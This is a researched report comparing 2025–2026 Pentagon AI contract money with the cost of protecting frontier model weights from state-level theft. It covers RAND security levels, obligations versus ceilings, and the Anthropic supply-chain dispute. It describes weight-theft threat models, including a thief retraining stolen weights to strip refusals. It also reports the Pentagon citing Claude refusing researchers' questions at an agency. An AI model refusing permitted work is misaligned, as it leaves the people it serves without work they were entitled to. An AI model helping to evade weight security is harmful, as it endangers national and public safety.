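# Could defense contracts pay to protect frontier AI model weights from state-level theft?

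## What sums are being compared, and why?

A frontier AI laboratory is a company that trains models at or beyond the limit of what existing AI can do. In 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave four American laboratories, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, agreements worth up to 200 million dollars each. Foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to want these companies' model weights, and protecting the weights from the best of those services would take far more than ordinary corporate security. This report compares the defense money with the cost of that protection to see whether the contracts could pay for it. The comparison is easy to get wrong because a contract's announced value is very different from the money a company can spend, and because "secure" means little unless the attacker is specified.

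### Why a state would steal a model

An AI model's weights are the very large collection of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives good answers. RAND (2024), an American research organization, put the size of frontier models in the terabytes, so the file holding the weights would fit on a few ordinary disks. To use a stolen model, thieves also need its architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers fit together, and computers to run it. They may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

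Stealing a model's weights saves a state the large cost of training it. RAND cited an estimate of 78 million dollars for training OpenAI's GPT-4, and a running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, the training budget would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Training costs have since risen, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) put the newest training runs close to 1 billion dollars. Those runs also need chips that American export controls aim to keep from rivals. A state that copies the weights gets the product of all that spending, data and research in one operation, though it still needs chips to run the model at scale.

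A rich state could afford a billion dollars, so the time it saves by stealing a model probably matters more than the money. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a successful thief could erase years of technological advantage. That looks too high for models already on sale, because the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, cites estimates that the best freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. AI Frontiers points out that a model a laboratory has finished but not yet released is more valuable to steal, especially if it can speed up research on its successors. Theft also removes the developer's control, since whoever holds the weights can retrain the model to drop its refusals, and the developer can neither monitor nor recall the copy.

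The research know-how behind the models is also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with this know-how, which is found in source code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A spy can sometimes pick it up from a glimpse of a screen. Weights are easier to protect because a laboratory can isolate them as a single object, but even perfect protection of the weights would leave the know-how exposed.

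### Five levels of protection

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each class as the protection a system needs to withstand those attackers. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below.

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random.
- SL2 can likely stop professionals in search of easy targets, including capable hacker groups that spend only moderate effort on any one victim.
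- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders, a class in which RAND also puts well-funded terrorist organizations and industrial spies.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state services, the kind that these services can mount more than a hundred times a year.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which run only a handful of them.

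The wording deliberately softens from "likely" to "plausibly" at the top level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the SL5 attacker as an institution with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. For scale, the Pentagon set aside at least 3.7 billion dollars for its own cyber operations in 2020, according to RAND. RAND concluded in 2024 that no organization could yet reach SL5. Engineers still had to develop some of the measures, and a company would probably need help from the national security community to put them all in place.

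The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a state's highest-priority operation. A laboratory could stop spending well short of SL5 if the first group is right, but it could spend the full sum for SL5 and still lose the weights if the second group is right.

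### Where laboratories stand

No laboratory publishes an audited security level, so every statement about current security rests on company claims or outside judgment. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that some developers had committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitment. They also cited research suggesting that AI data centers might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

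As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. But many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the attacks they know of from highly resourced states never become public. RAND also counts at least one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly by other routes.

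The latest assessment, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, was written after April 2026 and places the frontier companies at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, a control that lets only approved programs run, and with progress toward another. The company limits how much data can leave its network, but it enforces the limit at the network level, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. The essay also lists the company's recent lapses, including one in April 2026, when an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model is a less serious breach than copying its weights, but the group got in without the resources of a state.

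Other estimates run slightly lower. Lisa Thiergart, the lead author of the SL5 standard, estimated in an undated talk, *Security*, that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She stressed that no company states this publicly. Google came closest when it described its Gemini 2.5 model as "aligned with RAND SL2", according to AI Frontiers. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* is much harsher, likening the laboratories' security to Swiss cheese and citing an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. None of these sources puts a laboratory at SL4. SL3 is therefore a fair, slightly generous starting point, and the cost to be covered is that of moving from SL3 to SL5.

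### From ceiling to margin

Suppose the Pentagon signs an agreement with a laboratory and announces it as a 100-dollar deal. The 100 dollars is the ceiling, the most the government may pay under the agreement. The obligation is the amount officials legally commit, which is 1 dollar on the day of signing. The government can pay any of the other 99 dollars only if officials later commit more, which they may never do.

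The laboratory does some of the work and invoices the government, which pays 50 cents. The payment is an outlay for the government and revenue for the laboratory, though the two can differ for a while because accountants may record revenue when the laboratory does the work. The laboratory spends 35 cents on staff, computing and administration for the job. The remaining 15 cents is its margin, which it may spend on guarding its weights or on anything else.

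If the move to SL5 adds 10 dollars a year to the laboratory's costs, and all of these payments fall within one year, the margin covers 1.5 percent of the added cost. This percentage is the coverage ratio, the share of a year's added security cost that a year's margin on defense contracts would pay. Someone who used the ceiling instead of the margin would conclude that the contract pays for SL5 ten times over. The example's gap between ceiling and obligation is realistic, since public records so far show about 2 million dollars committed to each of the companies they cover, against ceilings of 200 million.

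The Pentagon might accept some security spending as a cost of the work, which would make it part of the 35 cents rather than the margin. But The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the contracts also required the companies to supply risk forecasting and "threat ideation exercises", in which they predict dangers that their own products might pose. A laboratory has to pay people to do that before it has any money left for security.

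The legal form of such a deal also affects what the government pays for. Under a prototype other transaction agreement (OTA), a company develops a prototype for the Pentagon outside the ordinary federal procurement rules. The two sides negotiate many terms that those rules would otherwise fix, including how the company accounts for its costs.

### Who expects contracts to help, and who doubts it

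Defense work could improve a laboratory's security by bringing in money or by putting pressure on the laboratory to improve it. The best-developed published case is about pressure. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketched several approaches for AI. In one, federal agencies could use a developer's AI models only after an outside assessor had checked the developer's security. Passing would make the developer eligible for government business, but the developer would pay for the security upgrade itself.

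Mitch and colleagues give this model only a middling rating for the security it would achieve. Developers can decline federal work, so strict requirements might drive them away. They also point to a loophole that lets companies offer models to federal agencies through government-approved cloud services without applying the full set of controls to their own development environments, where unreleased weights are likely to be. Their evidence from other defense rules suggests that companies may have to spend money before they earn any. Small firms report that the requirements for handling classified or sensitive material deter them from bidding. A frontier laboratory would not be deterred in this way, but it too would have to spend first.

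It is harder to find a named advocate for the claim that defense contracts would cover the cost of security. Several writers do say that companies cannot manage alone. AI Frontiers calls SL5 "prohibitively expensive for any single company". The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* calls for the government to work with developers on protecting their internal models, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls for federal support that includes money. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that private companies may lack the resources. For defense contracts to meet this need, they would have to be large and profitable enough, and the laboratory would have to spend the profit on security.

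The first doubt is whether the contracts are large enough. At the price AI Frontiers gives, a single training run costs about five times the ceiling of a 2025 award, so even an award paid in full would be small compared with what these companies already spend.

The other doubt is whether laboratories are short of cash. *Closing the AI Security Gap* asks for federal money, but it also reports that investors valued OpenAI at 852 billion dollars in March 2026 and Anthropic at 380 billion in February, and that the companies have put most of the capital they raised into computing power. Valuations don't measure cash on hand, but a company that can raise capital on those terms and stays near SL3 has either preferred other uses for the money or cannot buy what it needs.

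Miles Brundage, in *Why Security Comes First*, explains why a company might prefer to spend the money on things other than security. The company bears most of the cost of strong security, while the losses from weak security fall largely on the rest of the country or the world. A firm that moves first may also slow its research and lose the market to rivals. The post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* goes further and argues that even a safety-minded company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful competitors would then rush ahead. On this view, a company would spend extra margin from the Pentagon the same way it spends the rest of its money.

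Developers cannot simply buy everything they lack. Bengio and colleagues note that governments hold classified intelligence about attackers that developers don't have. Brundage adds that secure chips, data centers and security clearances take longer to arrange than the interval between model generations. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team thought SL5 might take five years of research and development as well as massive investment. On that estimate, a company that already had all the money would still need years to reach SL5.

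These disputes leave open whether a frontier laboratory's revenue from defense contracts could plausibly fund SL5 protection of its weights, in whole or in part, and arithmetic can partly answer that. "Revenue" here means money the government actually pays. Only the margin on that revenue counts toward the funding, plus any security costs that the Pentagon agrees to bear. The expense to be funded is the added yearly cost of moving from about SL3 to SL5, since a laboratory would pay for SL3 anyway to keep out criminals. Whether a laboratory would spend the money this way is a separate question, and according to Brundage's account of the incentives, it would need some push to do so.

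## How much have the 2025 Pentagon awards actually committed?

Public records show that the Pentagon has committed just under $8 million under its four 2025 agreements with frontier AI laboratories, which have combined ceilings of $800 million. Each agreement began with an obligation of $1,999,998, about one percent of its ceiling. OpenAI's obligation had barely changed after nine months, according to a March 2026 record. The records for the other companies date from the summer of 2025.

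The announcements made it easy to mistake the ceiling for money already committed. CDAO (2025) called the 200 million dollars a ceiling, but the daily contract list from the Pentagon, which also calls itself the Department of War, gives each agreement "a value of" 200 million dollars (Department of War, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025*, 2025). Google's announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), mentions the ceiling in its opening paragraph but not in its headline.

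### The four agreements

The Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement in mid-June 2025 and the other three on July 14. The later figures in the table come from HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts. Its record *HQ08832590012* covers OpenAI, *HQ08832590014* covers Anthropic, and *HQ08832590015* covers AIQ Phase, which is almost certainly xAI's contracting entity.

| Company | Agreement number | Date | Ceiling | Obligated at award | Latest total obligated | End date | Latest record |
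|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | June 16, 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | about $2.0 million | June 15, 2027 | HigherGov, March 31, 2026 |
| Google | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | July 14, 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 | July 2026 (estimate) | Department of War, July 14, 2025 |
| Anthropic | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | July 14, 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | about $2.0 million | July 14, 2027 | HigherGov, August 15, 2025 |
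| xAI (as AIQ Phase) | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | July 14, 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | about $2.0 million | July 14, 2027 | HigherGov, August 15, 2025 |

OpenAI's row matters most because its record is the only one from 2026. By March 31, 2026, officials had extended the agreement's end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The record doesn't include a reason for the extra dollar, which may have let officials register an amendment that carried no new money. HigherGov also lists the agreement as 50 percent complete, and a two-year term starting in June 2025 reaches that point in mid-June 2026. If HigherGov keeps that percentage up to date, its record showed no further changes as of mid-June 2026.

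The later end dates for Anthropic and AIQ Phase probably don't reflect new business. In its notices, the Pentagon estimated that all the work would finish in July 2026, but from the start Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years.

The federal record on HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as worth at most $1,999,999, all of it already committed, though the same page reproduces the Pentagon's $200 million notice. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted in July 2025 that the $800 million total assumed CDAO would exercise all its options to buy more, which was not guaranteed.

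These records don't list outlays, but outlays cannot exceed obligations, so each company can have received at most about $2 million under the recorded part of its agreement by the date of its record. Spread over a two-year term, that is about $1 million a year. According to Breaking Defense, OpenAI reported $10 billion in annualized revenue in June 2025, which is more than $2 million every two hours.

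### The company called AIQ Phase

xAI's name does not appear in the Pentagon's contract list. The link to AIQ Phase rests on elimination. CDAO named four recipients: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hold agreements under recognizable names, with numbers ending in 0012, 0013 and 0014. Number 0015 has the same ceiling, the same first obligation and the same description of the work as the agreements with Google and Anthropic. The Pentagon awarded it to AIQ Phase on the day that CDAO announced xAI's award, which leaves no other company that could be xAI.

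Other facts about AIQ Phase fit this reading. HigherGov's *AIQ Phase* lists it as a Wyoming company, founded in May 2024, that first registered for federal contracts on July 1, 2025, two weeks before the award. An anonymous online dossier, Ithildin's *xAI*, places its registered address at an xAI office in Palo Alto. That is weak support, since the dossier gets dates wrong and HigherGov puts the company's headquarters in San Francisco, but the argument by elimination doesn't depend on it. A search of federal records for "xAI" would therefore miss this agreement and might miss later ones.

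### How one percent compares

A small first obligation is normal at the Pentagon. Some awards on the July 14 list have much higher maximums and much smaller first obligations, while officials funded others in full on the first day.

| Award | Maximum value | Obligated at award | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance at Tinker Air Force Base (Alutiiq) | $464.1 million | $15,000 | 0.003% |
| Maintenance at Tinker Air Force Base (KTH Services) | $419.4 million | $301,308 | 0.07% |
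| Each frontier AI agreement | $200.0 million | $2.0 million | 1% |
| Systems engineering (BAE Systems) | $172.4 million | $9.3 million | 5.4% |
| Upkeep of a communications system (Lockheed Martin) | $58.5 million | $5.8 million | 9.9% |
| Bomb racks for patrol aircraft (L3Harris) | $34.4 million | $34.4 million | 100% |

The share committed depends mostly on what officials are buying. L3Harris is to deliver 31 sets of bomb racks at a known price, so the Navy could commit the whole sum. The Tinker contracts set a maximum for repairs that the Air Force will order as needed. The AI agreements look more like the repair contracts, but the laboratories have less assurance of further orders. An air base needs repairs every year, so orders under the Tinker contracts will almost certainly build up until the contracts end in 2031. The Pentagon is not obliged to keep ordering AI prototypes, and OpenAI's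 recorded total grew by at most a dollar in nine months.

At first, the short term of OpenAI's agreement suggested that the money would flow quickly. In June 2025, Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* contrasted the agreement, which was due to finish in about a year, with other big Pentagon technology contracts, whose huge advertised totals are spread over many years with only a small percentage guaranteed. The agreement's end date is now in 2027 and the obligation is still at one percent, so it now looks much like those contracts.

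A high ceiling does not guarantee that a program will go well either. The Pentagon also used an OTA for the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), Microsoft's augmented-reality headset for soldiers, with a ceiling of $22 billion, 110 times that of each AI agreement. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, calls the effort ill-fated.

### What the companies must deliver

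The most complete account of the work comes from more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The government heavily redacted many of the pages.

All four companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for uses ranging from logistics and military intelligence to warfighting, and to give the Pentagon access to their best language models. Anthropic says it will fine-tune its prototypes on Pentagon data, which means continuing to train an existing model on the military's own material.

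Much of the remaining work is advice. The companies' engineers and policy experts take part in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through their decisions in a simulated scenario. They also comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, train military staff, and brief officials on how well current models perform and what later ones may do. Google also agreed to lead seminars on responsible AI and to report on how America's adversaries use the technology.

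The listed work requires highly paid staff. If one engineer or policy expert costs a laboratory $500,000 a year in pay and overheads (an assumption, not a figure from the contracts), the obligated $2 million would pay for two people over the two-year term, with nothing left for computing, administration or profit. A company that does a substantial share of the work for that sum is probably losing money on it, and may accept the loss in the hope of larger orders.

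The payment terms add to this risk. The Pentagon's notices describe each award as a "fixed amount" agreement, so the two sides set the price in advance. Under such agreements, the government normally pays when the company reaches agreed milestones, and the company keeps any money left over or covers any overrun. The notices list no milestones, and The Intercept describes the duties without a payment schedule, so it is unclear how much of the 2 million dollars depends on finished prototypes and how much on briefings and exercises.

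The Intercept's article does not mention a clause that pays a company to protect its model weights. This is weak evidence that no such clause exists, because the article is mainly about military uses of AI and the redactions could hide one. But such a clause would be out of place in a $2 million prototype agreement.

The agreements may give the companies more to protect. An information-sharing provision lets them receive test datasets, briefings on military missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. A model fine-tuned on military data could retain some of that data in its weights, so a thief who copied the weights might also get military information. The companies' own briefings carry risks too, because they spread knowledge of current and future models to more people and offices.

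### What the amendments added

The Pentagon expanded the project as it went on, but the public dollar figures did not change. According to The Intercept, later versions of the contracts list additional deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

The best-documented changes concern OpenAI, which agreed in February 2026 to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. An amended contract dated February 27 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and help its staff set up and use the system. They may serve in theaters of war and at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or specialized field. The government completely redacted the amendment's section on "System Oversight". The papers released so far for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government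 has not yet released their contracts for classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign an equivalent deal.

There is a dispute over which text OpenAI signed. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a version of the contract labeled P00003 called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom turns down requests. A separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. OpenAI says that the released text was an early draft and that the Pentagon removed the clause at the company's request. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the released text was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

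The disputed clause does not concern money, but if the government cannot say for certain which version it signed, its released documents are weak evidence of any single term, including a payment term. The dollar figures do not depend on those documents, because they appear independently in the Pentagon's own notices and the contract database.

The Intercept reports no separate sum for OpenAI's classified deployment, and the database entry from a month later shows no new money beyond the extra dollar. The public evidence does not show whether OpenAI is absorbing the cost or the Pentagon is paying for it through an unpublished order. If OpenAI is absorbing the cost, the most prominent expansion of any of the four agreements has so far left the company with less money to spend on security.

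OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the Pentagon has confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use OpenAI's services under the agreement. Serving those agencies would require a new, separately priced contract.

### OpenAI's agreement with Cyber Command

OpenAI's largest recorded defense commitment comes from a different part of the Pentagon, US Cyber Command, which signed a one-year OTA with the company for "AI platform training" in October 2025. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists its value as 3.5 million dollars, all of it obligated. The database classifies the work as information technology instruction, so it probably consists of teaching staff to use AI tools.

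The government has obligated the full ceiling of this agreement, a commitment 75 percent larger than the one under the $200 million award. Poulson calls it OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government, but the database records an obligation, and the payments may come later. OpenAI's recorded commitments from the two agreements total about $5.5 million.

Almost nobody noticed the Cyber Command agreement when officials signed it. Months later, the only human-written discussion Poulson could find was a LinkedIn post by a procurement analysis company. The Pentagon's daily list leaves out small awards, and the smallest entry on July 14, 2025 was worth $8 million. Other agreements worth a few million dollars, with OpenAI or the other laboratories, could easily exist unreported.

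### What the public records miss

OTAs are hard to trace. Poulson explains that because they fall outside the ordinary procurement rules, the law exempts them from disclosure on USAspending, the government's public website for federal spending. Until recently, researchers could look them up without an account in an older database, the Federal Procurement Data System, but the Trump administration has been phasing out that access. Since late February 2026, the system's main website has redirected visitors to SAM.gov, another government site, which requires users to log in and limits automated searches. Poulson found that the older system's data feed still worked when he wrote.

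The records also contain errors and some deliberate fakes. To demonstrate a weakness, the cybersecurity researcher Ronald Lovelace inserted two false one-dollar subawards to OpenAI into official databases and reported the problem to the government. A subaward is money that a contractor passes on to another company. Lovelace told Poulson that he could have entered any amount. HigherGov also has outdated details, such as an Anthropic entry that still lists Dianne Feinstein, who died in 2023, as a senator for California. These faults cast little doubt on the sums for the four agreements, because the opening obligations in the database match the Pentagon's notices to the dollar wherever both exist, and none of the entries includes a subaward.

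Spending missing from public contract databases is a bigger problem than false entries. The databases leave out classified awards, so an order to run a model on a classified network could be worth millions and never appear. Sales through other companies are also hard to see. Anthropic says that its Claude models work inside products from the data analysis company Palantir on classified networks, and that the versions it builds for national security customers run on Amazon's cloud infrastructure. CDAO likewise gives military staff access to commercial models through platforms that other firms operate. In arrangements like these, the Pentagon usually pays the operator, which pays the laboratory under a private contract, so the laboratory's share would not appear under its own name.

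The ceiling does limit how much undisclosed money the four agreements can provide. Officials would have to raise it or sign a different agreement to pay more. If classified orders used up every remaining dollar, each laboratory would receive 200 million dollars over two years, or 100 million a year, a hundred times the recorded rate of about 1 million a year. In the spring of 2026, the unclassified part of OpenAI's total was still at the very bottom of the range between those two rates.

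## How much defense money has come since, and can a lab rely on it?

The Pentagon used frontier models much more widely in 2026, but no figure has emerged for what it pays the labs for the new work. A lab can also easily lose this business. After Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, the Pentagon barred the company from its supply chain. Six months later, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other vendors.

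### Eight companies on classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. It did not disclose how much it would pay any of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*. An official told the newspaper that some of the companies had active contracts and others would get formal contracts later.

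Only part of this is new business for frontier labs. OpenAI said its place on the list referred to the deal it made earlier in the year. The public record of that deal shows one extra dollar. Among the others, only Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are linked to the 2025 awards. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly sell the cloud computing that other companies' models run on. A person familiar with Nvidia's agreement said it covers the company's Nemotron models and not its chips.

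The sums may have grown since the spring. The latest public record of OpenAI's agreement dates from March 31, and federal agencies do much of their buying just before the fiscal year ends on September 30. Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026) cites a study of federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, in which the last week of the fiscal year accounted for 8.7 percent of annual spending, almost five times the average week. The public figures for the four 2025 agreements would not include an order signed in that week of 2026.

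Officials can also place such an order quickly through Tradewinds, a CDAO marketplace where a company posts a video of up to five minutes about its product. Once reviewers accept the video, buyers across the Pentagon can skip many of the usual competition rules, and they have sometimes awarded a contract in less than a week. Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026), which relays an investigation by Wired, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the participants and reports that the marketplace had led to more than $3.26 billion in awards by February 2026. That total covers all vendors, and none of the three laboratories has confirmed using Tradewinds for its current agreement.

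The Pentagon can put up to $500 million into a single OTA without notifying Congress, two and a half times the ceiling of a 2025 award. It could therefore sign a much larger deal with a lab quickly and with little publicity, though no sign of one has surfaced.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's broadest rollout of commercial models is GenAI.mil, a portal it opened in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31, 2026, cleared to handle sensitive unclassified data, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. No price is publicly known for any of the three.

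The price matters because the portal has many potential users. If the Pentagon paid $20 a month for each of 3 million people (an assumed price, close to what individuals pay for a chatbot subscription), it would spend $720 million a year. Three vendors sharing that equally would each get $240 million, more in one year than the ceiling of a 2025 award.

The real figure is probably far lower. Federal agencies have had access to Claude for a dollar, under an offer that was due to expire on October 31, 2026. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that the replacement charges by usage, at a 40 percent discount and with no minimum spend. If GenAI.mil also charges by usage, the vendors' income depends on how heavily people use it. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports one official's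 complaint that the portal had no way to build agents and no API access, which would let other software call the models directly. Those uses run up large bills because they consume far more computing than a person typing questions.

### The wider federal market

The federal government's AI contracts as a whole involve much larger sums. Denford, Dawson and Desouza counted these contracts three times in the Brookings Institution report *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026). They searched a commercial database of federal contracts for descriptions containing "artificial intelligence" or "AI". For each count, they totaled the obligations and the contract ceilings, which they call potential value. The last column of the table shows obligations divided by potential value.

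| Count | Contracts taking effect | Obligated | Potential value | Share obligated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

Obligations, the money the government has committed, grew more than tenfold between the last two counts, while potential value, the amount it might spend, grew twentyfold. The committed share of potential value fell from about three-quarters in the 2022 count to about one-thirteenth in the 2026 count.

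The drop seems to come mainly from the type of contract. Denford and colleagues found that most of the potential value is now in contracts that set a separate price for each order. Like the Tinker repair contracts, these can start with almost nothing committed. Many contracts in the latest count are also new, so the obligated share of their value will probably rise as orders come in.

The growth figures are less reliable than the overall direction. The three counts cover a little over five years, 20 months and 30 months respectively, so the increases between them are not annual growth. The totals may also overlap. Denford and colleagues report 657 Pentagon contracts for 2024, but their whole sample for that count has only 489, which suggests that some figures include contracts from the earlier count. Their keyword search also catches contracts in which AI is a small part of the work and misses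 AI purchases described in other terms.

These totals are sums of contract values, though Denford and colleagues sometimes call them a budget. If the latest count covers only its own 30 months, the $7.2 billion averages about $2.9 billion a year. Even if all of it came from the Pentagon, that would be about 0.3 percent of a defense budget that The Intercept describes as nearly a trillion dollars. The Pentagon could buy far more from the laboratories if officials chose to.

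Very little of the money can be traced to frontier laboratories. The opening obligations under the four 2025 agreements total $8 million, or about 0.1 percent of the $7.2 billion. Their combined ceilings equal 0.9 percent of the potential value. Even these shares hold only if the Brookings count includes the agreements, and it may not, because OTAs are hard to trace. Denford and colleagues found that large established vendors now dominate the market, and the big firms they saw enter it in 2024 were Booz Allen Hamilton, Palantir and Accenture Federal Services. Any payment these firms make to a laboratory for its models is not in the public record.

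In July 2025, the Army signed an agreement with Palantir that allows up to $10 billion in purchases over up to 10 years. In March 2026, it signed one with a $20 billion ceiling with Anduril, a maker of drones and other autonomous weapons. Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, said, "There’s no money attached to it, this is just a contract vehicle." If the latest Brookings count includes both agreements, they make up almost a third of its potential value.

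Some suppliers do get follow-on orders. On August 31, 2026, the Army ordered the first eight production units of a battlefield intelligence system, worth $127 million to Palantir and $65 million to Anduril. Palantir reported $809 million in US government revenue for the three months to June 30, according to Observer. That figure includes civilian agencies, but it slightly exceeds the combined ceilings of the four laboratories' agreements over two years. The government therefore pays some software companies enough that it could matter for security, but the laboratories have yet to show that they receive money on that scale.

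### How the Pentagon dropped Anthropic

Anthropic's models were already in use in classified military systems when its talks with the Pentagon broke down in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not agree without contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed the formal determination four days later, on March 3, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The public announcement was therefore on February 27, the date on OpenAI's amended contract for classified networks.

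The designation also threatened Anthropic's indirect sales, because it let the Pentagon order its contractors to remove Claude from their defense work. Officials asked some contractors to certify that they did not use Anthropic's products. Such a ban closes most of the military market to a lab that sells through companies like Palantir and Amazon.

The Pentagon took much longer to stop using Claude than to ban it. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in March to help pick targets in the war with Iran. On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said work on Palantir's systems, including the military's Maven Smart System, had switched months earlier. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply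 Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on November 20 that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

Infobae reported that public records still listed an active agreement between Anthropic and CDAO in October. A lab can evidently keep an agreement and its ceiling even when it has little prospect of another order under it.

#### The two accounts

The Pentagon argues that commanders cannot depend on a supplier that may object to how they use its product. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), its lawyers cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if a model stopped carrying out requests during an operation. Michael has described Anthropic's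 restrictions as much broader than the two restrictions the company cites. He told CNBC that its terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

Anthropic regards the designation as punishment for its public statements on AI safety. It also argues that Congress wrote the law with hostile foreign suppliers in mind. In October, 17 former national security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, backed the company in a court filing. They argued that Hegseth announced his decision and the Pentagon supplied its reasons afterward. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the problems with refusals.

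#### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On August 27, a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under one of them, a military procurement law that covers the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company, and issued a permanent injunction.

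On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which refers to "any person" who might manipulate a product. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that, because of this wording, the majority held that the Pentagon did not have to show hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought it did.

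Two parts of the majority's reasoning matter for any lab that hopes to rely on defense revenue. The Pentagon skipped steps that the law requires before it excludes a supplier, and the judges treated this as harmless error. They also found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed version. Every lab trains its own models and can update them, so the same reasoning could apply to any lab that fell out with the Pentagon over permitted uses.

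Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and on November 18 the administration urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Until the court rules otherwise, the exclusion stands despite the victory in California.

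### What this means for a security budget

The former Anthropic security staffer estimates that a lab could take five years to build protection against the most capable states. The 2025 agreements last only two years, and the Pentagon took a little over six months to replace most of what Anthropic supplied.

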